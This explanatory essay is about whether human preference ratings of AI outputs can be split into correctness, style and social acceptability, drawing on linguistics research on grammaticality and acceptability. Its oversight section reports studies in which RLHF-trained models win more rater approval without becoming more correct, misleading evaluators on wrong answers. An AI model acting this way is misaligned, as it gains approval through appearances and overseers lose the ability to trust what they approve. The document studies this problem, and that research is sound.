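# Separating correctness, style and social norms in human ratings of AI outputs

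## What does a preference rating record, and why try to split it?

Companies that build language models, programs that write text in response to requests, shape them partly by asking people which outputs they prefer. A rater (many papers write "annotator") scores one output or picks the better of two. That overall judgement is a preference rating. A language model that does the same job is a model judge. Developers use preference ratings to compare models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

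A rating is a single verdict on a text that can be good or bad in several respects, such as correctness, readability and politeness. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the factors combined in that one number, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the rating interface. Whether these factors can be separated afterwards is an open question. Linguists face a related problem, since a speaker can report how natural a sentence sounds but cannot directly report whether it conforms to a grammar.

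### From a choice to a training signal

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on the method, describes the usual ways of collecting ratings. In an early interface at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a rater held a conversation with the model and chose between two candidate replies on an eight-point scale. The scale ran from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other and had no midpoint, so the rater had to lean one way. Arena, a public site that ranks models by visitors' votes, lets them declare a tie. Some products collect only a thumbs up or thumbs down. Raters can also score a single output from 1 to 5, but developers mostly keep such scores as extra information and train on comparisons.

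Even when raters mark how strongly they prefer a reply, developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary label before training, with one reply "chosen" and the other "rejected". A rater who slightly preferred a reply and a rater who found the alternative intolerable then produce the same record. When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to preserve the strength of preference by requiring a larger score gap for strongly preferred replies. It dropped this method for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at scale.

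Lambert points out that the chosen reply need not be correct. The rater only has to prefer it to the others shown, and every reply may be wrong. In mathematics and some other fields, developers can avoid this problem by pairing a solution that passes a check with one that fails it, which gives them a label for correctness alone, but preferences matter most where no such check exists.

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it in a few steps. Suppose each output has some positive strength p that nobody observes. The chance that output A beats output B is A's share of their combined strength:

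P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Now write each strength as p = exp(r), so that r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by exp(r_A). The result is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r is a latent variable, which analysts infer from the ratings it is supposed to produce. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and an output with a high score may still be poor. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation and notes that others are possible.

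A reward model extends this to outputs that no rater has seen. Developers usually take a language model and add a layer that returns one number for a request and an answer. They then adjust it to make the quantity −log P(chosen beats rejected) as small as possible over the whole set of comparisons, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down. In the next stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The language model π is adjusted to increase

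average reward − β × (distance of π from its starting point)

where the second term is a penalty, with a weight β that the developer sets, for drifting too far from the original model. Nothing in this procedure looks at why an answer won. Raters do work from written instructions, and the set that OpenAI released for its InstructGPT model in 2022 ran to pages of guidance on ranking helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Outsiders can rarely check what became of such guidance. Lambert knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

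### Correctness, comprehension, style and social acceptability

Proposals to split a rating usually divide it into three components. Correctness is whether the output is true or does what the task requires, regardless of who reads it. Style is how the same content is written, including its length, layout, tone, confidence and complexity. Social acceptability is whether the output conforms to a group's norms about what one may say, and how, in that situation.

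Tone can involve both style and social acceptability. A rater may dislike a curt sentence because they prefer warmth, which is a matter of taste. The sentence may also break a social rule that most people around the rater would recognise, in which case the objection would still hold even if the rater liked curtness.

Comprehension, meaning whether the rater understood the output well enough to judge it, should be considered separately from correctness, style and social norms. Unlike correctness, it depends on the reader, so it can differ between two raters of the same answer. A valid proof stays valid even if neither rater can follow it. A rater who does not understand an answer cannot judge whether it is right but still has to vote, so the vote must rest on something else, such as how sure the answer sounds. Comprehension is therefore less a quality that raters reward than a condition for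 correctness to affect the rating. Style can also affect comprehension, since dense prose is harder to check than plain prose.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the "lens model" from research on judgement to ratings of AI responses. In this model, a reader cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly and infers it from cues in the text. The paper's data come from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Up to four models answered each participant's opening message, and the participant gave every answer an overall score from 1 to 100. After the conversation, the participant rated the top-scoring answer on seven attributes, including factuality, fluency, safety and creativity, and reported how much each had mattered to the choice.

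This design does not fully separate the parts of a rating, although it collects a score for each part as well as an overall score. A participant's factuality score records how factual the answer looked to that participant. The chosen answers averaged 79 out of 100 on factuality, but that average doesn't show how many of them were true. Participants also rated these attributes only for the answer they had already put first. The overall scores, which cover every answer, tracked length, formatting and refusal wording at least as closely as they tracked text measures that Chen and colleagues designed to match the seven attributes. This may be partly because those measures were poor proxies for what people perceived.

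### One vote for a wrong answer

A made-up case shows what a single vote doesn't record. A user owes £12,000 at 6% a year, with interest charged monthly, and pays back £200 a month. The user divides the debt by the monthly payment, gets 60 months, and asks the model to confirm the date of the last payment.

The rater picks Answer B, although Answer A is right and B is wrong. Answer A reads: "No. You forgot the interest. It takes 72 payments, so six years." Answer B thanks the user for setting out the figures so clearly, gently mentions that interest will add a little, and presents the working in a tidy table. It adds one year's interest, £720, to the debt and divides by 200 to get 64 payments, but the bank keeps charging interest after the first year.

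The rater may have missed the error. They may have followed the table, seen nothing wrong and concluded that A had miscounted, or they may not understand loan interest well enough to judge either answer. Another rater might have suspected B's figure but cared more about the clear layout than about the last eight payments. Or perhaps the layout made no difference, and A seemed rude to someone who had asked an honest question.

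Suppose the score in the Bradley-Terry model is the sum of three parts, each as the rater perceives it. The table shows B's lead over A under each explanation.

| Why the rater picked B | Correctness | Style | Social acceptability | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the error | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Preferred the layout | −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Found A rude | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |

Each row gives B a 73% chance of winning. If a thousand raters of the same kind repeated the comparison, we could estimate the total more precisely, but we still couldn't determine the three columns. The reward model's training step is also the same in every row, because it raises B's score and lowers A's by an amount that depends only on the total. Which of B's features (the table, the thanks, the faulty sum) raise the scores of future answers then depends on which answers won in the other comparisons.

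The remedies differ, however. A rater who missed the error needs a calculator, more time or a repayment schedule to check against, or the developer needs a rater who knows about loans. If the rater chose B for its layout, the developer can show both answers in the same layout, or estimate the effect of layout across many votes and subtract it. The developer may also reasonably decide that a preference for tables is legitimate and train the model to put A's figures in one. If A seemed rude, the developer needs to find out whether other people would agree. If they would, the developer has reason to train the model to correct people more politely, but if this rater is unusually sensitive, the developer needs more raters. A developer who wrongly blames the layout and removes the table will leave a rater who cannot calculate interest just as likely to miss the next error in a polite answer.

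### Why the split matters for oversight

A single misjudged loan would do little harm, but training reinforces whatever earns the score, over a very large number of answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that RLHF tends to conflate: whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves it, and what reward it receives in training. Because the training reward imitates human approval, it inherits the raters' blind spots, and a model can win more approval without becoming more correct.

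Wen and colleagues tested this on questions about long passages, which raters had three minutes to judge, and on short programs, which they had ten minutes to judge. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. Among wrong answers, the share that raters accepted rose by about 24 points for the passages and 18 for the programs. A later re-analysis of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argues that major bugs may account for much of the effect, and its corrected version of one experiment found no support for the original claims. The re-analysis does not challenge the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and the distinction between the three quantities holds whatever the true size of the effect.

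Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, extend this reasoning to work that people are bad at judging. They focus on AI agents that do safety research, where many tasks have no clear criteria and human judges make systematic errors. On such tasks, they argue, approval does not indicate correctness, because training removes the errors raters notice and mark down but keeps the ones they overlook. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where review is weakest. They describe a mechanism and do not test it with a new experiment, and they grant that many errors in current models' research are still relatively easy to catch. Their argument explains why the components of a rating matter more as models improve. A combined score still reflects a good deal of correctness when raters can check the work, but it may mostly reflect style and social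 acceptability when they cannot.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as a research problem in its own right. Its Alignment Project funds outside work on the risks from misaligned AI, and *Our priority research areas* introduces the agenda. The part on human raters, *Cognitive Science*, lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of "systematic human error". AISI explicitly assumes that each output has a quality someone could in principle know, even if nobody can tell at once, and that the model has more expertise in the task than its raters. It asks, among other things, whether it helps to weight confident raters more heavily, pool several raters' votes, let raters discuss before voting or give them more time. It also notes that people judge the trustworthiness of human experts by surface features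 such as tone, confidence and crispness, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. If they do, they could favor answer B in the loan example, which has the better surface features.

The assumption of a knowable quality fits the arithmetic in the loan example well, but it fits the charge of rudeness less well, because people from different groups can disagree about rudeness without any of them making an error. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal with organisers from AISI, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask the more basic question of what human feedback signals measure. They note that psychologists have long documented how irrelevant alternatives shift people's choices and how an initial figure skews later estimates, but that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text.

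The companion paper *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. People's judgement is biased and shifts with context. They hold different values and dispute them. Their attention and the amount they can review are limited, as is their ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and they can check only work within their expertise. These bottlenecks don't match the three components one to one, but some correspond to the rival explanations of the vote for B. Limited attention or limited expertise would let the wrong sum go unnoticed, and biased judgement could favour the tidy table. Contested values bear on whether A was rude, and a rater with more expertise or more time would not settle that question.

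## What happened when linguists tried to separate acceptability from grammaticality?

Linguists relied on people's ratings long before AI developers did. To work out the rules of a language, they ask its speakers which sentences sound right. The answers measure acceptability, which is how good or natural a sentence seems to a speaker. Linguists usually want to know about grammaticality, which is whether a sentence follows the rules of a grammar, and they have to infer it from acceptability and other evidence. Developers who infer correctness from votes have much the same task.

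### Chomsky's distinction

Chomsky distinguished grammaticality from acceptability in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He used "competence" to mean speakers' knowledge of their language's generative grammar, a finite set of rules that specifies which strings of words are sentences. Speakers know these rules without being able to state them. "Performance" is what speakers do with that knowledge on a particular occasion, when they may be tired or distracted. Grammaticality belongs to competence and acceptability to performance. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (2024) quotes a passage in which Chomsky lists memory limitations, intonation and style among the other factors that affect acceptability besides grammaticality.

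To study competence, a linguist proposes rules, works out which sentences they allow, and compares the result with speakers' judgements. If speakers reject a sentence that the rules allow, the linguist can change the rules or attribute the rejection to memory or style. That explanation is sometimes right, but it can also protect a mistaken theory from evidence against it.

Schütze (2019), in *The empirical base of linguistics*, a reissue of his 1996 book, argued that linguists should treat judgements as "metalinguistic performance" and not as pure data. A person judging a sentence must read and understand it, interpret the question and choose a response, and factors other than grammar can affect each step. Schütze surveyed differences between people (such as literacy and linguistic training), features of the task (such as instructions, order and speed) and features of the sentence (such as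 context, word frequency and spelling). He complained that linguists usually applied no experimental controls and often relied only on their own judgements. But he thought judgements could still support linguistic theory, because much of their variability might come from non-grammatical factors rather than from differences in speakers' grammars.

Linguists have not always distinguished the two terms in practice. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, searched for studies that used "acceptability judgment tasks" or "grammaticality judgment tasks". They found reports under both names that used exactly the same technique, so the different names do not mean that participants were responding to different things.

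### Mismatches in both directions

Linguists defend the distinction between grammaticality and acceptability by pointing to grammatical sentences that sound bad and ungrammatical ones that sound good. Without such sentences, the distinction would make no practical difference.

English lets a speaker add a clause after a noun, so "The manuscript was missing a page" can become "The manuscript that the student was studying was missing a page." Adding another clause after "student" gives "The manuscript that the student who the catalog had confused was studying was missing a page." This doubly centre-embedded sentence is simplified from one in *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* (Langsford, Stephens and colleagues, 2019). It is grammatical, but most readers get lost because they have to remember three nouns before they reach the first verb. Deleting "was studying" leaves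 "the student" without a verb and makes the sentence ungrammatical, yet English speakers often rate such sentences higher after the deletion.

"More people have been to Russia than I have" shows the opposite mismatch. Many readers accept it at first, but it has no coherent meaning. A comparison that starts with "more people" needs a second number of people, and "than I have" doesn't supply one. Linguists call such sentences grammatical illusions.

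The same negative word can make an ungrammatical sentence seem better and a grammatical one seem worse. In "The bills that no senators voted for have ever become law", the word "ever" needs a negative word in the right structural position. The "no" is inside the clause about senators, so the sentence is ungrammatical, but people can still find it acceptable. De-Dios-Flores (2019), in *Processing Sentences With Multiple Negations*, replaced "ever" with "never". The new sentence is grammatical, but the "no" disrupted readers when they reached "never", as shown by both reading times and ratings.

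### Hymes's four questions

Memory and misreading explain these examples, but they do not explain why a well-formed, easily understood sentence can be the wrong thing to say. In *On Communicative Competence* (1972), the linguistic anthropologist Dell Hymes argued against Chomsky that a person who knew every rule of grammar but not when to speak, or what to say to whom, would not be a competent member of any community. He proposed four questions to ask about an utterance, each of which can be answered as a matter of degree.

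| Hymes's question | An utterance that fails it | Nearest part of a preference rating |
|---|---|---|
| Is it possible under the rules of the language? | "Him would have been fired" | Correctness, by analogy |
| Is it feasible for people to produce and understand? | The sentence about the manuscript | Comprehension |
| Is it appropriate to the situation? | "Sit down and be quiet", said to a judge in court | Social acceptability |
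| Do people actually say it? | "Merry birthday" | Style, in so far as familiar wording sounds better |

The last column is only a rough match, which Hymes did not intend. His list separates processing difficulty from social appropriateness, whereas Chomsky's "performance" can easily become a single heading for everything except grammar. Hymes also treated appropriateness as something speakers know, and therefore as worth studying in its own right.

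People who rate a sentence low may be reporting a social rule while believing that they are reporting a grammatical one. Some varieties of English allow "I didn't see nothing" to mean "I saw nothing". *What Are (Un)Acceptability and (Un)Grammaticality?* (Tubau, Etxeberria and colleagues, 2021) describes research suggesting that English speakers' grammars can generate such sentences, but that contextual factors lead speakers to rate them low. It also describes experiments on a Dutch and German construction that breaks a rule taught in school, roughly like saying "taller as me". Readers processed it differently from both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Researchers who want to know the social rule have to ask about it separately, for instance by asking what other people would find appropriate.

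What people say also differs from what they accept. In research from the same collection, Russian speakers gave higher ratings to the more frequent variants of a construction, but the variants they rated highly were not always the most common.

### How often experts and crowds disagree

We can't estimate how common mismatches are from examples chosen to show them. Juzek (2025), in *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)*, compared linguists' labels for English sentences with ratings from ordinary speakers and found that grammaticality and acceptability agreed in about 83% of cases. Many sentences fell between clearly good and clearly bad. If half of the sentences were grammatical, random guessing would match the labels 50% of the time, so 83% would be about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

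The Japanese figures are similar. In *JCoLA* (2023), a dataset of sentences with linguists' labels, individual raters agreed with the labels for 75.9% of judgements on a sample of 200 sentences, and the majority vote agreed for 79.5%. Taking a majority should cancel out many individual slips, but it raised agreement by only 3.6 points. Raters as a group therefore seem to have disagreed with the linguists on most of the remaining fifth. In another part of the dataset, with 1,751 sentences, the compilers deleted the 380 on which the majority disagreed with the label, which necessarily raised agreement there from about 78% to 100%. This filtering makes the benchmark cleaner, but it removes the sentences most likely to show that acceptability and grammaticality differ.

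How researchers choose their raters can also inflate agreement. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.753 between one linguist's scores and the average of five crowd workers' scores, although some individual workers' scores correlated with the average at only about 0.44. But the workers had first passed a test of whether they agreed with the linguist. A company that hires only raters who agree with its own staff would inflate agreement in the same way.

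This doesn't mean that linguists' published judgements are generally unreliable. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) collected judgements from 936 participants on 148 contrasts sampled from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the results generally agreed strongly with the published judgements. Linzen and Oseki (2018) retested published Hebrew and Japanese contrasts that they already considered questionable, so their finding that about half failed to replicate is weak evidence about the literature as a whole. It does show, however, that some disagreements come from expert error.

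Langsford and colleagues cite structured interviews in which Schütze asked people about their ratings of sentences on which experts and crowds had disagreed. For at least some of these sentences, people had responded to something outside the linguists' analysis. For example, an unfamiliar word could lower a rating, or a person could have a different interpretation in mind. A percentage of agreement counts these cases and expert errors alike as disagreements, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

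### The dispute over gradience

Traditional grammars classify sentences as either grammatical or ungrammatical, but people's acceptability ratings vary by degree. Linguists call this gradience and disagree about its source. Grammar itself might be graded, or it might be yes-or-no, with memory, plausibility and other influences making the ratings graded. Chomsky moved between the two views in his early work.

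Lau, Clark and Lappin (2017) argued for a probabilistic account in which grammatical knowledge is itself a matter of degree. *Evaluating Grammatical Well-Formedness in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) describes how Lau and colleagues machine-translated English sentences into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back, which gave 2,500 sentences with varying amounts of damage. People judged the sentences as natural or unnatural, rated them on a four-point scale, or rated them with a slider from 1 to 100. In Qiu and colleagues' analysis of the four-point ratings, the original sentences averaged 3.4. Sentences translated through Norwegian scored 0.42 lower, Spanish 0.56 lower, Chinese 1.06 lower and Japanese 1.35 lower.

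These averages fall gradually, but the translations damaged more than grammar. One sentence originally claimed that a motion could take place only in a liquid medium. After translation into Chinese and back, it read, "The necessary motion in addition to the liquid medium does not occur." This breaks no obvious rule of English, but it is awkward and means something different from the original, so a low rating could reflect either problem.

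Language models offer another approach because they assign a probability to any string of words. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) tests whether that probability, adjusted for sentence length, predicts crowd ratings of 100 sentences from a syntax textbook. The correlations for three models of the time were between 0.45 and 0.58. The highest accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings.

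Sprouse and colleagues (2018) replied that the choice of measure matters. According to Langsford and colleagues, the 2018 study used three. The gradient measure was the correlation between predicted and observed ratings, the categorical measure considered only the rank order of sentences, and the "experimental-logic" measure counted correct predictions about whether two carefully matched sentences would differ in rating. Linguists' yes-or-no labels did well on rank order and matched pairs but could not predict exact ratings at all. A probabilistic model predicted exact ratings well but did worse on the other two measures. One interpretation is that linguists' analyses and models trained on text capture different properties of sentences.

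Matched pairs can help isolate one influence on any rating that mixes several. If two sentences share their meaning and nearly all their words, most other influences affect both equally and cancel when a researcher subtracts one rating from the other. In many published pairs, however, the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences do not express the same message, so *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) filters its pairs for similar meaning.

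Langsford and colleagues point out that a single underlying quality could also produce these results. They draw on signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a sentence gives a reader an impression of well-formedness, random noise shifts this impression from moment to moment, and the reader accepts the sentence if the impression exceeds a cut-off. If the sentence's true quality is above the cut-off by a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, the reader accepts it about 60% of the time. If the reader concentrates and halves the noise, they accept the same sentence about 69% of the time. Two tasks with different noise or cut-offs can therefore give different patterns while measuring the same quality.

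The dispute matters in practice to anyone who trains a model to predict sentence ratings, because the model might learn one component of the ratings and fail to learn another. Langsford and colleagues compare this danger to a known problem in computer vision, where image classifiers learned to rely on texture more than on shape because texture predicted the labels well. For a reward model, the component it fails to learn could be correctness.

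### Asking people for both judgements

Langsford and colleagues tested whether people can separate grammaticality from acceptability by asking for each judgement on 433 sentences. They chose most of the sentences to make the two judgements as likely as possible to differ. The set contained 112 centre-embedding sentences, 124 sentences testing agreement between subject and verb, 69 testing words such as "ever", and 48 comparisons, some of them like the Russia sentence. The other 80 came from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and expert labels and crowd ratings had disagreed on them. Together, the sentences formed fifteen types.

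The researchers recruited 324 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 189. Most of those excluded, 108 people, had given an unexpected answer to one of two check sentences, "Him would have been fired" and "Sarah expected to get a good grade". Others had finished in under four minutes, had left questions unanswered or were not native speakers, and some were excluded for more than one reason.

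Each participant rated one block of 30 sentences for grammaticality and another for acceptability, in random order, and never saw the same sentence twice. For grammaticality, the instructions told them to reject any sentence with an error, however small, and accept any sentence without one, however ugly or unclear. For acceptability, they judged how natural each sentence sounded. The researchers illustrated the difference with Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is well formed but makes no sense. Participants had to pass a short quiz before starting. Both scales had six points, coded from 0 to 5.

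| Sentence type | Linguists' view | Mean acceptability | Mean grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement error, plural–singular | Ungrammatical | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Agreement error, singular–plural | Ungrammatical | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Full centre-embedding | Grammatical | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Centre-embedding without its second verb | Ungrammatical | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Comparison illusion | Ungrammatical | 3.0 | 3.3 |
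| Ordinary comparison | Grammatical | 3.8 | 4.1 |

When instructed to judge grammaticality rather than acceptability, people rated agreement errors, such as "The slogan on the posters are offensive", lower and centre-embeddings higher. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, an overall change in strictness cannot explain the difference. People also answered grammaticality questions slightly more slowly and used the ends of the scale more often, in 48% of responses compared with 31% for acceptability.

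But the ratings did not reproduce the linguists' classification. Full centre-embeddings, which are grammatical, scored 1.8 for grammaticality, below both kinds of agreement error. They also scored below the ungrammatical version that lacks the second verb, even though raters had been told to look only for errors. The comparison illusions should have scored higher for acceptability than for grammaticality, but they scored lower, by the same margin as ordinary comparisons. For the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences, the instructions made no detectable difference. Asking a separate question moved the ratings towards the expert view for some sentences, but much of the mismatch remained.

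### What state-trace analysis can detect

Two sets of scores can differ even when people are judging the same thing, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers give different numbers for the same temperature. Langsford and colleagues therefore used state-trace analysis, which tests whether two kinds of rating could both come from a single latent variable.

The method starts with a graph. Each sentence type becomes a point, with its mean acceptability on the horizontal axis and its mean grammaticality on the vertical axis. Now suppose that one hidden quality w, overall well-formedness, produces both ratings:

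acceptability = f(w), grammaticality = g(w)

The analyst does not need to know f or g, and assumes only that neither falls as w rises. A sentence type with more w than another therefore cannot score lower on either rating, apart from noise. Both ratings must then put the sentence types in the same order, so the points must lie along a single rising line, straight or curved. If two independent qualities produce the ratings, the points need not lie on such a line.

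Scores can therefore move in opposite directions even if both ratings measure a single quality. A rising curve can lie above the diagonal at the bottom of the scale, where grammaticality scores are higher than acceptability scores, and below it in the middle, where they are lower. Full centre-embeddings are at the bottom and agreement errors are in the middle, so one curve could pass near both.

What would count against a single quality is a reversal of order. The table contains one: plural–singular agreement errors beat centre-embeddings without a second verb on acceptability, by 2.9 to 1.8, but lose to them on grammaticality, by 2.1 to 2.2. A gap of 0.1 could easily be noise, so the analyst needs to judge all the reversals together. The procedure has three steps:

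1. Find the values closest to the observed means that put the sentence types in the same order on both ratings, and measure how much worse they fit than values free of this restriction.
2. Generate many artificial datasets by resampling the real responses, in a way that assumes a single order is correct, and measure the misfit in each.
3. Count how often the artificial misfit is larger than the real one. This proportion is the p-value.

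Langsford and colleagues found larger misfits than the observed one in 18% of the artificial datasets (p = 0.18), so they could not reject a single latent variable at the usual 5% level. The points appeared to follow an S-shaped curve. The researchers suggest that people who judged grammaticality may have applied the same sense of well-formedness with less noise and more caution. That fits the slower responses and the lower scores for agreement errors. It is less clear why more caution would raise the scores of centre-embeddings, unless people also changed how they used the low end of the scale.

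The result does not show that there is only one quality. Langsford and colleagues ran 315 simulated experiments in which two latent qualities produced the ratings, and varied how closely the two were correlated. The test tended to detect both qualities when their correlation was below 0.9 and often missed the second one when it was higher. Two distinct qualities could easily be that closely correlated if most sentences are good on both or bad on both. The fifteen sentence types may also have been too few, or the wrong ones, to reveal the difference. One pair in the table still hints at a second quality. Comparison illusions and singular–plural agreement errors both averaged 3.0 for acceptability, but 3.3 and 2.4 for grammaticality. A single curve relating grammaticality to acceptability would have to rise very steeply around 3.0 to fit both.

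The response labels may also explain some of the difference between the ratings. The grammaticality scale ran from "definitely not grammatical" to "definitely grammatical", so it measured confidence, whereas the acceptability scale measured degree. Researchers could run the same test on ratings of model outputs, but they would need outputs that rate high on one supposed component and low on another, and two scales worded identically except for the quality being rated.

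### Grammaticality and acceptability inside language models

Researchers can look for the distinction in language models as well as in people's ratings. A model turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a direction in these vectors that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They averaged the vectors of the grammatical sentences, averaged those of the ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

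θ = mean(grammatical) − mean(ungrammatical)

They centred the vectors, then classified a new sentence x as grammatical if θ·x, which measures how far x points along θ, was above zero. This is a probe, a simple classifier used to test whether a model's internal state contains some piece of information.

They tested 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Probes built from sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook succeeded on 13% of 67 grammatical tests in the smallest model and 94% in the best one. A probe succeeded if it beat a probe with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points, so success does not imply high accuracy. In the five models with the strongest signals, average accuracy on English was about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

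Li and Kim then checked whether the probes were tracking something else. To rule out probability, they built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, and accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. To rule out general acceptability, they used datasets that vary in plausibility, truth, how easily a reader can picture the sentence, and other properties that affect people's judgments. Grammaticality probes succeeded on these in about 11% of cases, compared with 56% when applied across different grammatical tests, so the signals overlap somewhat.

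They next subtracted the overlap. If φ is the direction for a property such as plausibility, then

θ′ = θ − [(θ·φ) / (φ·φ)] φ

is the grammaticality direction with its component along φ removed. The new probes worked almost as well as the originals. When Li and Kim instead removed an average of directions from other grammatical tests, the probes could no longer tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which shows that the subtraction can destroy a signal when it targets the right one. They conclude that their original probes picked up a mixture of grammaticality and acceptability, with grammaticality dominant.

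This is better evidence for two separate signals than anything in Langsford and colleagues' ratings, but it concerns models rather than raters. It also depends on having labels for each property in advance, and social appropriateness was not among the properties Li and Kim removed. Juzek found that machine learning models predicted acceptability considerably better than grammaticality. The two results are compatible because separating many sentences somewhat better than chance is easier than reproducing linguists' labels sentence by sentence.

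### Limits of the analogy

When a linguist and a crowd disagree about whether a sentence is grammatical, no independent check can show who is right. Linguistic theory would have to decide, and it rests largely on judgements like the ones in dispute. Some linguists deal with this by treating acceptability as their working measure of grammaticality, as *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* notes. It is often easier to establish whether a model's answer is correct. A repayment schedule shows that the loan in the earlier example takes 72 payments, whatever any rater thinks. Developers are closer to the linguists' position when they have no such check, as in much of the safety research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

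A native speaker's reactions are evidence about a grammar because the grammar describes what such speakers know. A rater's reaction to a loan calculation is not evidence about compound interest in the same way, and many raters could make the same mistake. Averaging over more people therefore helps a linguist more than it helps a developer whose raters all lack the relevant expertise.

The tasks also differ. Participants in Langsford and colleagues' study spent about eight seconds on each sentence, scored it by itself, and didn't need the information in it. Someone comparing two answers from a model wants help with something and may have to weigh several claims in each answer. Style mostly gets in the way when linguists measure grammar, but a clear layout can make a correct answer more useful to the person who asked for it. That person also usually has to pick one of the answers, whereas the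 study's participants could give every sentence a low score.

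## Can raters score correctness and style separately when asked to?

The obvious way to split a preference rating is to ask several questions instead of one. In the loan example, a form could ask whether the number of payments is right, whether the answer is clear and whether its tone suits the user. If a rater marked Answer B as wrong but clear and polite, the developer would know that B won even though the rater noticed the error. This works only if each score depends on the quality being asked about. When Langsford and colleagues gave people separate instructions for grammaticality and acceptability, a single underlying quality could still explain both sets of ratings. The same could also be true of separate ratings of a model's answers.

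### The halo effect

Thorndike (1920) studied army officers' ratings of the men under them. The officers scored each man separately for physique, intelligence, leadership and character, yet the scores tended to rise and fall together. For one group of three raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". He concluded that raters formed a general view of a man as good or inferior and let it influence every separate score, which psychologists call the halo effect.

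Some raters showed the effect more strongly. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of the cadets' intelligence correlated at 0.51 with his ratings of their physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Physique should be a much poorer guide to intelligence than leadership is, but in these ratings it correlated with intelligence almost as strongly.

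A high correlation does not prove a halo, however, because good qualities often do go together. Suppose that

score for a quality = the quality itself + halo

and that two qualities are unrelated, each varying as much from person to person as the halo does. Half of the variation in each score then comes from the shared halo, so the scores correlate at 0.5. They would also correlate at 0.5 with no halo at all if the qualities themselves were related to that extent. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher needs an independent measure of each quality or an experiment that changes one and leaves the other alone. Both are easier with model outputs than with officers, since a researcher can check an answer's facts or have a model rewrite it in another tone.

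### A checklist of ten errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, used both approaches. They took 900 outputs, some from four language models of the time and some written by people. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd raters answered yes or no to whether each output contained each of ten errors:

- harmful or offensive content
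- bad grammar or spelling
- claims to do things a chatbot cannot do, or to be a person
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a Lasso regression to find out which errors lowered the overall score. The regression starts from a baseline score and subtracts a weight for each error that the first group had marked. It chooses the weights that minimise

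prediction error + 0.01 × (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term pushes a weight to zero unless keeping it improves the predictions enough. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. The four with zero weight were the rarest, appearing in under 1% of outputs, so the result doesn't mean that raters tolerate harmful content.

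Raters marked factual errors more often than refusals, so rarity does not explain the low weight for factual errors. The raters who gave overall scores may have cared little about factual errors or failed to notice them. The raters with the checklist may also have missed many. In that case, answers with unmarked errors would have counted as correct in the regression, which would have underestimated how much a factual error lowers the overall score.

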